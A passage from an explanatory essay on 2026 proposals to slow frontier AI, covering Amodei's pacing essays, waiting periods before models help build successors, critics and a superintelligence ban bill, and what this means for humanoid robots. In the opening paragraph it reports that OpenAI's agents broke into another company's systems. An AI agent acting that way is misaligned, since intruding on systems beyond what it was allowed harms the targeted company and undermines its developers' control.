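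The pace had already begun to change for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

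Amodei's September essay cited those break-ins and the growing use of AI to build AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

Others refused. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

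### Speed limits since October

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law to slow it. One of the proposal's five principles is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

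The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company develops a new model every six months and cannot do any of that work during the wait. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of new models by about 7 per cent, and a 90-day wait by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the previous model in the meantime.

Critics doubt that the voluntary measures do much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have started, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. The article concedes that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing also mentioned a delay, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI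 labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think a slowdown is not enough, and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. They are concerned with how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei is concerned mainly with how fast it gets there. If AI above a certain level can never be safe, his waiting periods only postpone the harm, but a permanent ban needlessly gives up the benefits if more work can make it safe.

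The events of 2026 show that companies and governments can delay AI models by weeks or months. They are weaker evidence that anyone can slow a whole industry for years. The employees' statement and Amodei's essays are not yet a public response by Liu's test, because they create no enforceable duty. Humanoid makers might also find it harder to coordinate than AI labs, since dozens of well-funded companies build humanoids and only a few train the most capable AI models.

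### Whether the proposals cover robots

The main proposals of 2026 are about AI models, not robots. The employees' statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, refers only to "the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei's five principles cover risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on self-improvement and the pace of frontier AI. According to 24 Chasa, his September essay also listed possible international agreements, beginning with a ban on clearly dangerous uses of AI. Governments could perhaps apply such a ban to some armed robots, but it would not limit how fast companies develop or build robots in general.

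Calls specifically about robots had aims other than slowing development. In July 2026 Chinese regulators and industry experts asked for the "healthy and orderly development" of humanoids and clear ethical limits on robots sold as emotional companions, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). A3 had been lobbying Washington to help the industry grow.

A limit on frontier AI would still affect some robots, because developers increasingly use general models to control them and would have to wait for the next model. The limit might not apply at all to companies that train their own robot models, as Generalist does.

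Meanwhile, factories would keep building robots, and the overhang would grow. If the number of humanoids kept doubling every six months, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would leave 4 to 16 times as many of them in place when the better model arrived. The delay could still be worthwhile, but manufacturers would need to use part of it to secure the robots' software updates and fit off switches that work without software.
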